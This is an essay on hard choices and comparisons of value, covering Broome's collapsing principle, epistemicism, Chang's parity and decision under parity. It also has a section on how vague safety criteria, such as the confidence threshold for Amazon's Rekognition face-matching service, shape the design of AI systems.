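Broome defends the collapsing principle mainly by arguing that it takes very little to make one thing better than another, just as a pair of scales needs to tip only slightly for one object to be heavier. If a candidate is definitely not worse than B and might count as better, she has an advantage over B, and that should be enough to make her better.

Broome adds a thought experiment about Canberra, where suburbs are named after great Australians. Suppose the next suburb must be named after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one, and the contenders are Exe and Wye. Suppose also that Wye is definitely not the greater of the two, while the claim that Exe is greater isn't false. Exe should obviously get the suburb, and Broome argues that this could not be obvious unless Exe were the greater Australian.

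That inference is doubtful. Suppose a blurred photograph of a race shows that Exe either won or tied with Wye. It would be wrong to give the only medal to Wye, so if someone must get it, it should obviously be Exe. But it doesn't follow that Exe won. This example is about what people know, whereas Broome's is about what is true, but in both we can see whom to choose even if it isn't true that he is ahead.

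### Clocks, cavaliers and holidays

Several philosophers have looked for cases in which one thing is definitely not worse than another, but it is unsettled whether it is better. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's Argument against Value Incomparability*, describes two alarm clocks that are identical except that one is waterproof. The waterproof clock is certainly no worse, but there may be no definite answer to whether it is a better alarm clock, because alarm clocks rarely get wet and it may be indeterminate whether water resistance counts in their favour. The collapsing principle implies that the waterproof clock is better. Broome replies that it can't be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to a thing's value.

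Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, avoids this reply with an example of two prospective cavaliers. They are alike in every relevant way, except that the first is clearly not bald and the second is borderline bald. Baldness definitely makes a man a worse cavalier, so the only open question is whether the second man is bald. He is certainly not the better cavalier, but it seems indeterminate whether the first man is better. Carlson suggests Broome could respond that a man who is borderline bald must at least be *balder* than a man who clearly isn't bald, and so has a definite disadvantage. Gustafsson answers that the principle behind this suggestion has counterexamples of the same kind.

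Luke Elson claims in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2013) that the principle leads to a contradiction. He prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France might count as better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is definitely better. But France and Ireland are equally good on any sharpening on which France is not large, so France can be definitely better only if it is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China shows that France is definitely not large.

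Gustafsson thinks the principle can survive this case, because Broome could allow a borderline large country to be better than one that isn't large. But Broome accepts Elson's counterexample in his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), and gives up the claim that the principle always holds. He still expects it to hold in common cases, because he finds Elson's preference highly contrived and knows of no more natural property with the same structure. Employers, however, often use pass-or-fail criteria. If all that matters for a post is whether an applicant speaks fluent French, a borderline fluent applicant is in the same position as France.

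Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose the weaker principle that if one thing is definitely not worse than another and might count as better, then it is either better *or equally good*. This principle fits Elson's case, since France is either better than Ireland or just as good on every sharpening, and it still rules out a hard zone. Broome does not accept it, because he sees no independent reason to believe it once the original principle has failed.

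Garcia and Werkmaster (2024) consider stranger comparisons, such as whether the colour green is less tasty than pancakes. They think defenders of the principle need to explain which asymmetries amount to a real advantage. The scales don't help, because they measure only one thing.

### A hard zone with blurred edges

Without the collapsing principle, step 4 of Broome's argument fails, and a hard zone can have vague edges. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that allows several kinds of incommensurability. In this model, one option is better than another when we ought to prefer it, so neither is better when we may prefer either.

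The hiring example can illustrate how this works. Suppose the employer may use any of several weights, and one candidate is better than another only if she is ahead at all of them. The permitted range definitely includes everything from 0.45 to 0.55 and definitely excludes everything below 0.4 or above 0.6. In between, it is vague which weights she may use. The line of candidates then divides like this:

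- Above a teamwork score of about 5.33, the candidate is definitely better than B.
- From about 4.73 to 5.33, she is definitely not worse than B, and it is vague whether she is better.
- From about 3.11 to 4.73, she is definitely neither better nor worse.
- From 2 to about 3.11, she is definitely not better, and it is vague whether she is worse.
- Below 2, she is definitely worse.

A, who scores 4, is in the hard zone, and so are candidates who score slightly higher or lower. This arrangement is consistent. The candidates between 4.73 and 5.33 violate the collapsing principle, so anyone who finds the principle obvious will reject the arrangement, but using the principle to prove it impossible would assume what is in dispute.

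In his 2022 chapter, Broome offers other evidence against hard zones. A candidate's standing relative to B should improve steadily as her teamwork score rises. Vagueness explains this, because she comes out ahead on more and more sharpenings. In a hard zone the improvement seems to stop, because a candidate with 3.2 and a candidate with 4.7 are both definitely not better than B and definitely not worse. Broome describes this evidence as inconclusive, since a defender of hard zones might explain the gradation differently, for instance by saying that the candidate with 4.7 needs less improvement to become better than B. He also thinks vagueness best explains what goes wrong when someone makes a series of hard choices and ends up with an option worse than one they turned down, though Chang disputes this.

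### When there is no such line

Chang also objects to Broome's line of options. Broome assumes that we can take a career, say in banking, and change it slightly again and again to get a series of careers, each a little better than the last. Chang gives two reasons to think this isn't always possible.

A small change can bring in a consideration that wasn't relevant before. If we keep raising the banker's pay, it may eventually buy political influence, and the career might then be better only by a standard that wasn't part of the original comparison. A small change can also make a career worse, because its value depends on how its parts fit together, just as adding salt improves a soup only up to a point and then spoils it.

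Broome's definition excludes some of these cases because it requires each thing on the line to be better than the one below it. A change that makes a career worse therefore doesn't produce the next career up. He also allows imaginary careers and any choice of which feature to vary, which makes a line easier to find but doesn't guarantee that one exists. The hiring line exists because the formula counts every extra point of teamwork as an improvement, and a real employer may have no such formula.

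Chang uses a similar line in her own argument for parity, which critics have likened to a sorites. She says she needs only one hard case with such a line, whereas Broome needs a line for every hard case. This objection is fair if he wants to show that *all* hard cases are vague. But a line does exist for A and B, so it doesn't help anyone who thinks A and B are on a par. In that case, she has to rely on the counterexamples to the collapsing principle, or on her separate arguments about stipulation and series of choices.

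### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists have a simpler reply to the small improvement argument. They hold that a single weight is correct and determines which candidate is better. If it is 0.48, B beats A by 6.56 to 6.4, but A+ beats B by about 6.59 to 6.56, so the slight improvement does change the result. If it is 0.55, A was already better than B. Whatever the correct weight is, either the first or the third step of the argument is false. On their view, the employer accepts both steps because she doesn't know the ranking and wrongly concludes that there isn't one.

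Like the uncertainty account, this implies that the employer is ignorant of a fact, but on this view no investigation could remove her ignorance. If you want to know which of two carrots is longer and one of them is locked in a safe, you can open the safe. But if a plump man is a borderline case of "fat", you won't find out whether he is fat, however carefully you weigh him, measure him or study the word. The growth rate of the tumour in the clinic is like the length of the carrot, while epistemicists think the weight in a hard case of hiring is like the boundary of "fat".

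The philosopher Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, explains this by arguing that the boundary of a vague word depends on how people use it, in ways too complicated to trace. Slightly different use would have put the boundary somewhere else, so anyone who guessed its exact position would be right only by luck. Knowing *w* would still be worth 0.2 points to the employer, but she should pay nothing for research into it, because no research could find it.

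Epistemicism alone doesn't rule out a hard zone, since the zone could have sharp edges that nobody can locate. Epistemicists who want to show that every hard case has a ranking therefore need a further argument, and two are available.

The first concerns equality. If any candidate in the supposed zone were as good as B, everyone else on the line would be better or worse than B, and there would be no zone. So a defender of the zone has to hold that the answer to "Are they equally good?" is definitely no for every candidate in it. But people who compare a painter with a musician are often unsure whether the two are equally creative, even when they know both artists' work well.

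The second argument relies on the word "good" having a hidden boundary. Suppose one applicant is just good enough to count as a good hire and a very different applicant falls just short. It seems to follow that the first is the better hire. Yet the two are so close, and so different, that nobody could tell which is better, so they are the kind of pair that was supposed to lie in the zone. The argument would count against parity as well as incomparability. It depends on the principle that something good is always better than something that isn't, which Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl also use. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) rejects their arguments from this principle. The principle may also have exceptions. On one view in population ethics, some lives are neither good, bad nor neutral, and a good life need not be better than one of these.

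The main obstacle to epistemicism is that it requires a sharp boundary nobody can detect. Chang finds it incredible that for every two very different careers there is an exact truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make one of them better, and that we are too stupid to discover it. Broome says much the same about colours. But Broome's own theory has a sharp edge at a teamwork score of 5.33, where "she is better than B" stops being true, and nobody can detect that edge either. The employer could not explain why her range of weights starts at 0.4 instead of 0.39, just as she could not pick out a single correct weight. In later work, Broome accepts that the edges of vagueness are themselves vague, but he leaves this out of his theory for simplicity. An epistemicist needs no separate account of these vague edges, because we can also be ignorant of where our ignorance begins.

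## Vague criteria in the design of AI systems

A moderator can apply a rule against harassment case by case without ever saying exactly where harassment begins, but a developer who automates the rule usually has to choose a cut-off. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that disputes about whether an AI system is safe or ethical often rest on vague criteria like this one, and that mathematics alone can't make them exact. A fuller journal version with the same title (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) adds a framework for deciding when developers should consult the people a system affects.

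### How "safe" becomes a threshold

The 2020 paper discusses a dispute over Rekognition, a facial recognition service sold by Amazon's cloud business. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded the service with publicly available arrest photos and searched them for matches to members of Congress. It reported several false matches, and a disproportionate 40 per cent of the wrongly matched politicians were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the system was biased and unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for high-risk tasks.

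The threshold is the score above which the service reports a match. Real scores are rarely exact probabilities, but suppose this one is, and call it *p*. Let *v* be the weight on avoiding a false match, so that avoiding a missed match gets the remaining weight, 1 − *v*. Then the expected costs are:

- reporting a match: *v*(1 − *p*)
- not reporting it: (1 − *v*)*p*

Reporting does less harm on average whenever *p* is greater than *v*, so the best threshold is *v*. At a threshold of 0.8, a false match counts as four times as bad as a missed one. At 0.95 it counts as 19 times as bad, and at 0.99 as 99 times. Whoever sets the threshold therefore sets a weight, much like the employer's *w*, perhaps without noticing. More photos could make the scores more accurate, but they wouldn't show how many missed suspects are as bad as one wrongful stop.

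Dobbe and colleagues argue that Amazon and the ACLU both wanted to protect people but had different people in mind. Amazon had settled the system's parameters through agreements with its customers, so it made sense for the company to say that the ACLU had used the wrong settings. The ACLU was worried about people who had no such agreement and on whom the police might use the system. The goal of a "robust" system leaves a similar question open, since engineers could improve the tool until it is fit for a city to use, or the city could reform its institutions before using it.

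### What a system could learn and what nobody has settled

The 2021 article distinguishes two problems that the earlier paper had given the same name. *Normative uncertainty* concerns unknown features of the environment that a system must learn to behave well. *Normative indeterminacy* is a lack of prior standards or consensus, which leaves the system's specification incomplete.

A police force that uses face matching can run a careful trial to measure the system's error rate on dark-skinned faces in poor light. But the acceptable ratio of false matches to missed matches may be indeterminate. If no law, professional standard or agreement fixes that ratio, there is no correct value for a learning algorithm to find.

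Dobbe and colleagues think that much research on AI safety overlooks this possibility. Researchers try to build machines that learn what people value, which assumes that an exact description of those values already exists or can be discovered. Dobbe and colleagues also draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations in it. A threshold that is safe when officers treat a match as a lead to check may be dangerous when they treat it as grounds for arrest.

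### Three responses and the feedback each favours

Dobbe and colleagues sort existing work on AI ethics and safety by the theory of vagueness they think underlies it. They pair each theory with a kind of feedback.

Dobbe and colleagues associate *epistemicism*, the view that vague terms have sharp but hidden boundaries, with MacAskill's work on moral uncertainty and the completeness axiom. They match it with feedback from preference learning, as in assistance games. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, proposes machines that treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence of what people want. Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour may be too sparse to learn from, and that collecting more of it can require surveillance. A police force could hardly learn the right threshold by watching the people in its database.

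However, they write that more information may reveal where a boundary lies. Williamson's epistemicism implies that no information could, so the position they describe is closer to the uncertainty account of hard cases.

*Ontic incomparabilism* holds that nothing in the world favours one definition of a concept over another, so even someone who knew everything about the universe couldn't show that a heap begins at a particular grain of sand. Dobbe and colleagues link this view to value pluralism, the idea that no single scheme could cover everything people value. The kind of feedback they associate with it is refusal, which means rejecting a system outright. Luke Stark, for instance, has compared facial recognition to plutonium and wants regulation so strict that hardly anyone would use the technology. A handful of American cities have banned their own agencies from using it. Refusal can stop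 a bad system, but Dobbe and colleagues doubt that it can produce a more just society without other kinds of feedback.

*Semantic indeterminism* is the view that a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about how to use the word. Persians and Romans could have set different minimum numbers of grains for a heap without disagreeing about the sand. Dobbe and colleagues place research on algorithmic fairness here, because it has produced many definitions of fairness and tools for measuring bias. Researchers in this field favour equitable outcomes as feedback, and companies check for them with those tools. But an exact measure of fairness may not match what people outside the field mean by the word. To find out, developers would have to learn what people want and also let them refuse. Otherwise somebody else makes the choice, as in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an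 AI law, which allowed providers to work out precise technical solutions at their discretion.

The classification is fairly loose. Mark Zuckerberg once bet that a mathematical law governs whom people care about. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz use his remark to illustrate semantic indeterminism in their 2020 paper but epistemicism in their 2021 article, where it fits better. They also changed their treatment of fuzziness, their name for the blurred boundaries of words. In a draft from June 2021, they call it a problem for AI development, but in the journal version they propose it as a commitment to keep development open to revision and debate.

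### Four activities, each with a dilemma

The paper proposes the Hard Choices in AI framework, which divides development into four activities that developers repeat as problems appear. The journal version no longer discusses Rekognition, but the example of a police force that wants to use a similar service can illustrate how the framework is meant to work.

*Sociotechnical specification* means deciding what the system is for, whom it serves and who is responsible for it. The dilemma is between inclusion and resolution. The force could consult victims, residents, defence lawyers and its own officers, but it has to end up with requirements that engineers can meet. Dobbe and colleagues advise developers to resolve in advance anything that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and to leave the rest to the people affected. It is unclear what "successfully" means here, because a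 system that finds many suspects and also causes wrongful stops succeeds for some people and not for others.

*Featurization* means choosing what the model can represent. A developer may leave out something that matters or include something that does harm. For Rekognition, the 2020 paper describes a choice between building limits on its use into the software and letting the algorithm use whatever signals make it most accurate. Dobbe and colleagues want not building the system to remain an option if people still object after consultation.

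During *optimization*, developers set the model's parameters and express "safe" as a number such as 0.8 or 0.99. They face a dilemma between verification, which checks the system against its specification, and validation, which checks how it performs in actual use. Amazon had tested its confidence levels extensively, but for common commercial tasks. It gave customers a slider to set the threshold and advice on settings for different uses. Dobbe and colleagues question whether this approach shows agreement among everyone concerned, since some thresholds seem arbitrary.

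*Integration* means putting the system to use under oversight. The dilemma here is between what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Amazon's customers can switch to another supplier, but people whose arrest photos are in the database can't easily withdraw. The 2020 paper suggests that Amazon could let vulnerable groups opt out, which would preserve exit, or require its customers to pass a user agreement on to anyone whose data the system uses. The agreement is supposed to preserve voice, but it informs people without giving them a say.

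Developers go back to an earlier activity when they meet *dissent*. Dobbe and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and define it as deliberate feedback that differs from earlier inputs and challenges the existing consensus. The ACLU's test is a good example, because Amazon's customers had little reason to search arrest photos for members of Congress. Such a test might lead developers to raise the threshold or reconsider whether the police should have the tool at all.

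The framework gives developers questions to ask but no method for answering them. Dobbe and colleagues call it a conceptual depiction and report no trial with developers. So it is unclear whether it would have led Amazon to a different threshold.

### Vagueness without disagreement, and the reverse

Dobbe and colleagues describe vagueness as the "ultimate source" of normative indeterminacy. But they use vagueness in safety criteria to mean the absence of unifying categories for judging whether a system is safe, which covers much more than borderline cases. If Amazon insisted on a threshold of exactly 0.8 and the ACLU on exactly 0.99, they would still disagree, though neither standard would be vague. Dobbe and colleagues' definition of indeterminacy is too broad in the same way, because it covers both a lack of standards and a lack of consensus, and this dispute would involve only the second.

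A standard can also be vague when nobody disagrees about it. *Metis AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who has to judge whether a personal project has made "reasonable progress" under the terms of a grant. No one else is involved, but the phrase doesn't determine the answer. The example illustrates what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture, in which a legal concept has a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases.

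But disagreement can produce the same pattern of responses as a hard case. Suppose two managers choose between A, A+ and B from the hiring example. One is certain that the weight of productivity should be 0.4, and the other is certain that it should be 0.6.

The first manager ranks B above both A and A+, and the second ranks B below both, but they agree that A+ is better than A. If the firm ranks one candidate above another only when both managers do, it can't rank B against A, or even against the slightly better A+. Neither manager faces a hard case, since each has a clear favourite. A designer who saw only the combined ranking might conclude that "good hire" is vague or that A and B are on a par, when in fact the managers disagree.

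A third manager with a weight of 0.55 would prefer A to B and break the deadlock by two votes to one. The vote gives the firm a decision, but it doesn't show that 0.55 is the correct weight or make "good hire" any clearer. It also wouldn't help a manager deciding alone who couldn't choose between A and B. Votes can also fail to produce a ranking, because with three or more criteria, one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third majority Z to X.

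### What the argument borrows from Chang

The 2020 paper presents Chang's view as a fourth approach to vagueness and applies it without claiming that it is correct. But Chang proposes parity as an alternative to vagueness, since she holds that options can be on a par even when the criteria are perfectly clear. The 2021 article defines parity differently, as a relation between values of comparable significance that nobody can directly measure as better, worse or equal. That failure to measure could equally come from ignorance or a vague standard.

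Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that Chang developed her ideas for a single agent or authority, while they apply them to groups with different interests and unequal power. Chang thinks that someone whose options are on a par can create a new reason for herself to choose one of them by committing to it. But if Amazon commits to accuracy in this way, that gives the people in the arrest photos no reason to accept the result. In the 2021 article, a "commitment" is instead a pledge that developers make to stakeholders about how a system will operate. Such a pledge can bind Amazon, but it doesn't resolve the hard choice for the ACLU.

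Incomparability is also not a kind of vagueness, because more exact criteria would not make incomparable options comparable. In the heap example, by contrast, the trouble is that nothing fixes the boundary. Refusing to use a technology does not depend on incomparability either. A city that bans facial recognition has presumably judged that it is better off without it, which is an ordinary ranking of two options.

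Much of the practical advice doesn't depend on the theory. Somebody has to choose the threshold whether the difficulty comes from vagueness, parity or disagreement. The formula for the best threshold doesn't give the value of *v*, so mathematics alone can't settle the choice. The people harmed by false matches should have a say in it. Even a defender of the uncertainty account has reason to consult them, because they know things about those harms that engineers don't.

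Dobbe and colleagues' diagnosis fails because much of what they attribute to vagueness is disagreement. This also weakens their claim that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety and not only a means to it. A police force that doesn't know how often its system is wrong needs to test the system more than it needs to discuss it. And a community could deliberate carefully about a system that still leads to the arrest of the wrong person.

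### Similar conclusions without vagueness

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) cites the 2021 article, but other recent work reaches similar conclusions without relying on vagueness or parity. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that aligning AI with human values is a problem of governance. LaCroix starts from the economics of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent, and identifies three sources of failure. The objective function may be a poor stand-in for the real goal, the principals may lack information about what the system is doing, or different principals may want different things. Fixing one of these problems does not guarantee progress on the others.

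Predictive policing shows why it helps to distinguish problems with a goal from problems with the data used to stand in for it. Its stated goal is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which mostly show where the police have been. It sends officers back to the same areas, where they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. This would happen even if everyone agreed on the goal. Better crime data would help correct this, but residents and police might still disagree about how much policing an area should have.

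Some philosophers hope that people who disagree about values can agree on a fair procedure for setting a system's objectives. LaCroix replies that such a procedure would not fix poor objective functions or hidden information, and that people with more power and expertise would probably influence it more. Both points also count against relying on deliberation as heavily as Dobbe and colleagues do.

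LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people, and claims that there are effectively no preferences that all of humanity shares. This may be too pessimistic, because the two managers disagree about B but agree that A+ is better than A, so a designer could at least rule out hiring A when A+ is available.

Agreement among the managers might not eliminate hard cases either. Wang argues that such cases can remain even when designers have dealt properly with moral disagreement and with combining different people's values.

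## Parity as a fourth way for options to compare

On Broome's theory, A is better than B, worse, or equally good, but nothing settles which. Chang thinks that A and B definitely stand in none of these three relations and are instead related in a fourth way, parity. To establish this she needs more than the small improvement test, because options that fail the test might be incomparable. She has to explain what parity is and show that A and B can still be compared.

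### A difference that favours neither option

In *Hard Choices*, Chang defines two options as on a par when the difference in value between them is not zero but favours neither. Lemon sorbet tastes much better than a saucer of mud, so that difference favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. Sorbet and apple pie are on a par. The difference between them is not zero, because they are delicious in very different ways, but it favours neither.

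| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is it larger than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | yes, A | yes |
| A is worse than B | yes, B | yes |
| A and B are equally good | no | no |
| A and B are on a par | no | yes |

Incomparable options have no difference in value at all, not even a difference of zero, so they don't appear in the table.

If two things differ in weight or length, one must be heavier or longer than the other. Chang thinks people find parity puzzling because they expect justice or beauty to work the same way. But values have qualities as well as quantities. A thimbleful of sorbet gives less pleasure than a large slice of pie, while a bowl of sorbet and an ordinary slice of pie are "in the same neighborhood". Chang proposes that two options are on a par if they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall and differ greatly in quality.

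She compares neighbourhoods to marks. Two essays can both deserve a B even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. But she admits that one B essay may be better than another very different one, in which case the neighbourhood was too large and the teacher needs finer marks, such as B+ and B−. She leaves open how to draw the neighbourhoods, which is a weakness. If we have to check that neither essay is better before we know whether the neighbourhood is small enough, we can't use the neighbourhood to show that neither is better.

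Parity is symmetric, meaning that it holds in both directions if it holds in one, but no option is on a par with itself. Parity is also not transitive, because A+ is on a par with B and B is on a par with A, but A+ is better than A. Equality is transitive, so parity can't be a kind of equality.

This matters even for sorting a list. Suppose a program receives the candidates in the order A, B, A+ and swaps two neighbours only if the second is better. Because B is on a par with both A and A+, the program makes no swaps and leaves A ahead of A+, even though A+ is better.

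### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Her *chaining argument* for their comparability adds an imaginary sculptor, Talentlessi, who is very bad. It runs roughly as follows:

1. By the small improvement test, Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative.
2. Talentlessi is comparable with Mozart, because he is clearly less creative.
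3. A series of sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing from the one before by a small improvement in a single respect.
4. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable.
5. So every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo.
6. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although none of the three usual relations holds between them. There must be a fourth.

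Nobody is likely to dispute step 2. The dispute about step 1 is the same as the one over the small improvement test. Most of the criticism concerns step 4.

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that the chaining argument is a sorites that exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". Step 4 resembles the claim that one fewer sneering reply never makes a difference. Suppose the worst sculptors are comparable with Mozart, Michelangelo is not, and the point where comparability ends is vague. Then no single step would seem to matter, which explains why step 4 is attractive, but the steps together would still lead from comparability to incomparability.

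Chang accepts that she has to show separately that neither the small improvement argument nor the chaining argument depends on vagueness. Her defence relies on the claim that people can settle a borderline case by stipulation but not a hard case. She could also point out that we know the sorites argument about heaps goes wrong somewhere, because we know that one grain isn't a heap, whereas nobody knows in advance that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. However, this difference shows only that her conclusion might be true. The chaining argument can't establish it, because arguments of that form so often lead from true premises to false conclusions.

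Andersson and Herlitz cite an earlier paper in which Andersson argues that step 4 of the chaining argument begs the question. In the hiring example, suppose somebody holds that one candidate is better than another only if she is ahead at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and that otherwise the two are incomparable. A candidate with 9 for productivity and 1.99 for teamwork is then worse than B, while one with 9 and 2.01 is incomparable with B. On this view, a difference of 0.02 points can determine whether two candidates are comparable. The view may be mistaken, but step 4 simply assumes that it is. Accepting step 4 would also leave very little incomparable, because a series of small changes connects most things to something obviously worse.

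### Choosing between incomparable options

Chang has another argument for comparability, which doesn't use a series. In *Hard Choices* she observes that people who face a hard choice sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options. She thinks this would be impossible if the options were incomparable.

Raz disagrees. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts and you want the pear. Raz thinks your wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it without making it the better dessert. Chang replies that if that desire already mattered to the comparison, Raz counts it twice. If it didn't, she argues, he has replaced the original choice with another one, in which what you want matters and the pear is better.

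Chang adds that each relation calls for its own response. If one option is better, you choose it. If two are equally good, you can rationally toss a coin, because you have concluded that it doesn't matter which you take. If they are incomparable, you have reached no conclusion, and taking one is what she calls plumping, which is not an exercise of reason. But people choose careers and places to live as rational agents, so she infers that these options are comparable.

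A defender of incomparability can answer with Sen's rule, on which it is rational to choose any option that isn't worse than any other. Neither of two incomparable options is worse, so you may choose either. Chang replies that "not worse" supports a choice only if some relation of value holds between the options. Her opponent denies that any does, so this argument, like step 4, will mostly persuade people who already doubt that reason can guide a choice between incomparable options.

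### Permission to prefer either

Rabinowicz replaces Chang's talk of differences with claims about preference. His chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection describes the set of all preference orderings that a person may permissibly have, and defines the relations of value from it:

- One option is better than another if we ought to prefer it.
- Two options are equally good if we ought to be indifferent between them.
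- They are on a par if we may prefer the first and may also prefer the second.
- They are incomparable if we ought to have no attitude of this kind, so that both preference and indifference would be mistakes.

Weighing the relevant respects differently can produce different permissible orderings. In the hiring example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 represents a preference the employer is permitted to have. She prefers B at 0.45 and A at 0.55. Neither preference is a mistake, so A and B are on a par. She ought to prefer A+ to A, because A+ ranks higher at every permissible weight.

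The same range of weights therefore means something different on each account:

| | Uncertainty | Vagueness | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight in the range is | a guess at the correct weight | a way of making "better hire" exact | a preference the employer may have |
| "A is better than B" is | true or false, but nobody knows which | neither true nor false | false |
| "A is better than B, worse or equally good" is | true | true | false |

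The middle column gives the supervaluationist version of vagueness. The last row gives a claim that is true on the parity account and false on the other two: A and B are comparable, but it is false that any of the usual relations holds between them. Suppose one employer uses a weight of 0.45 and another uses 0.55. On the uncertainty account, at least one of them has the wrong weight. If A and B are on a par, neither employer is wrong, even though they disagree about whom to prefer.

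We can't tell which account is right by watching what the employers do. A defender of vagueness can also say that an employer may hire either candidate, because neither is determinately worse. Rabinowicz's model shows that parity is a consistent idea, but it doesn't show that any two options are in fact on a par. Chang is sympathetic to the model but notes that it starts from a substantive theory of value, on which being good means being something people ought to favour.

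Other models use numbers without mentioning preference. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) represents each option as a vector, a list with one number for each dimension of a value, so A is (9, 4) and B is (5, 8). It argues that parity requires several dimensions and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. It describes two items as on a par when each is better than the other in some respects. Taken as a definition, this is too broad. A candidate with scores of (9, 7.9) would count as on a par with B because she is a tenth of a point behind on teamwork, even though she is far ahead on productivity and beats B at every weight in the range.

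Giving each option an interval of scores is simpler but loses information. As the weight goes from 0.4 to 0.6, A's total runs from 6 to 7, and A+'s runs from 6.16 to 7.24. If one option is better only when its whole interval lies above the other's, A+ is no longer better than A. Comparing the two candidates at the same weight, for each weight in a set, avoids this problem. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues more generally that no interval representation of value is compatible with parity, and gives a mathematical proof.

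### On a par without being roughly equal

Chrisoula Andreou argues in another chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book that options on a par need not be roughly equal in value. She proposes that two options are roughly equal only if anything considerably better than one would also be better than the other.

Suppose you could spend the summer volunteering at a homeless shelter or finishing a philosophy manuscript, and neither is better. Volunteering and also providing a temporary foster home for a needy child would be considerably better than volunteering alone, but it still may not be better than finishing the manuscript. If so, the original two options were not roughly equal, but Andreou thinks they can still be on a par.

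Such cases can arise in the hiring example. Two candidates could both score 9 for productivity, while one scores 5.2 for teamwork and the other 2.2. The first beats the second by 1.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the weight. Yet neither beats B at every weight or loses to B at every weight.

If options on a par needn't be close in value, we need another explanation of how they share a neighbourhood. Andreou uses grades to explain it. A committee awarding a dissertation prize might sort the entries into marginal, good, very good and excellent. Suppose it grades two physics dissertations as good, although one is considerably better than the other, and it can't rank either against a good dissertation in creative writing. The committee can't split the "good" class into two, with everything in one better than everything in the other, because the creative writing dissertation wouldn't fit in either.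 On Andreou's account, two options are on a par if they can't be ranked against each other but share a class in the most refined grading system that works for them.

This account doesn't need Chang's puzzling idea of a difference that has a size but no direction. But the classes explain less than they seem to. If everything in a higher class must be better than everything in a lower one, then two options that can't be ranked will always share a class, provided that one system can grade them both. The question is then when one system can do that. A defender of incomparability could say that the committee's "good" means different things for physics and creative writing, and that the shared label covers two separate scales.

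### Two boxes and a coin

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a further problem that parity raises when the chooser doesn't know which option she will get. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two boxes holds A's contract and which holds B's, and the employer hires the person whose contract is in the box she opens. The person whose contract is in the left box also gets a training course, which raises their productivity score by 0.4. So if she opens the left box, she hires either A+ or B+, where B+ is B with a productivity score of 5.4 instead of 5.

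In each cell of the table, the left box's score comes first.

| Weight on productivity | Heads: A+ left, B right | Tails: B+ left, A right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.16 and 6.80 | 6.96 and 6.00 | 6.56 and 6.40 |
| 0.5 | 6.70 and 6.50 | 6.70 and 6.50 | 6.70 and 6.50 |
| 0.6 | 7.24 and 6.20 | 6.44 and 7.00 | 6.84 and 6.60 |

The left box has the higher expected score at every weight. But if the coin lands heads, A+ and B are on a par, and if it lands tails, B+ and A are on a par. So the employer knows that the person in the left box is not better than the person in the right one.

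Hare concludes that she ought to take the left box. Every reason she has to take the right box, such as the chance of getting A, is also a reason to take the left one, which has the training course as well. His rule permits an option only if it has the highest expected score under at least one acceptable way of assigning values, and the right box never does.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, concludes that the employer may take either box. She argues from the case of a donor who must deliver cash to one of two charities that are on a par, a meal programme for homeless people and an arts programme in a poor school. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but he can't remember which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would welcome a lift. Every acceptable way of assigning values gives driving east the higher expected value,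 but Schoenfield thinks the donor may drive west.

She defends a principle she calls LINK. Under LINK, if you are certain that one option will turn out better, you must choose it, and if you are certain that neither will turn out better, you may choose either. Her reason is that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value. If you know that neither kale nor spinach will make you healthier than the other, a doctor who insists on spinach is no longer just looking after your health.

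She also questions Hare's point about reasons, arguing that if your reason for driving west is that it helps whichever charity is in the west, that isn't a reason for driving east. This reply is weak because the donor doesn't care where a charity is. Her appeal to the purpose of expected value is more persuasive.

Rabinowicz argues for Hare's conclusion in a different way. Adding the training course to the left box makes it better however the coin lands, because A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B. Without the course, the left box is exactly as good as the right one, because each has an even chance of holding A or B. Something better than one of two equally good boxes is also better than the other, so the left box with the course is better than the right box.

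Schoenfield's side can resist this only by denying that two boxes filled by the toss of a fair coin are equally good. They can do so consistently by saying that the boxes, like their contents, are on a par. But it is hard to see how two such boxes could differ in value.

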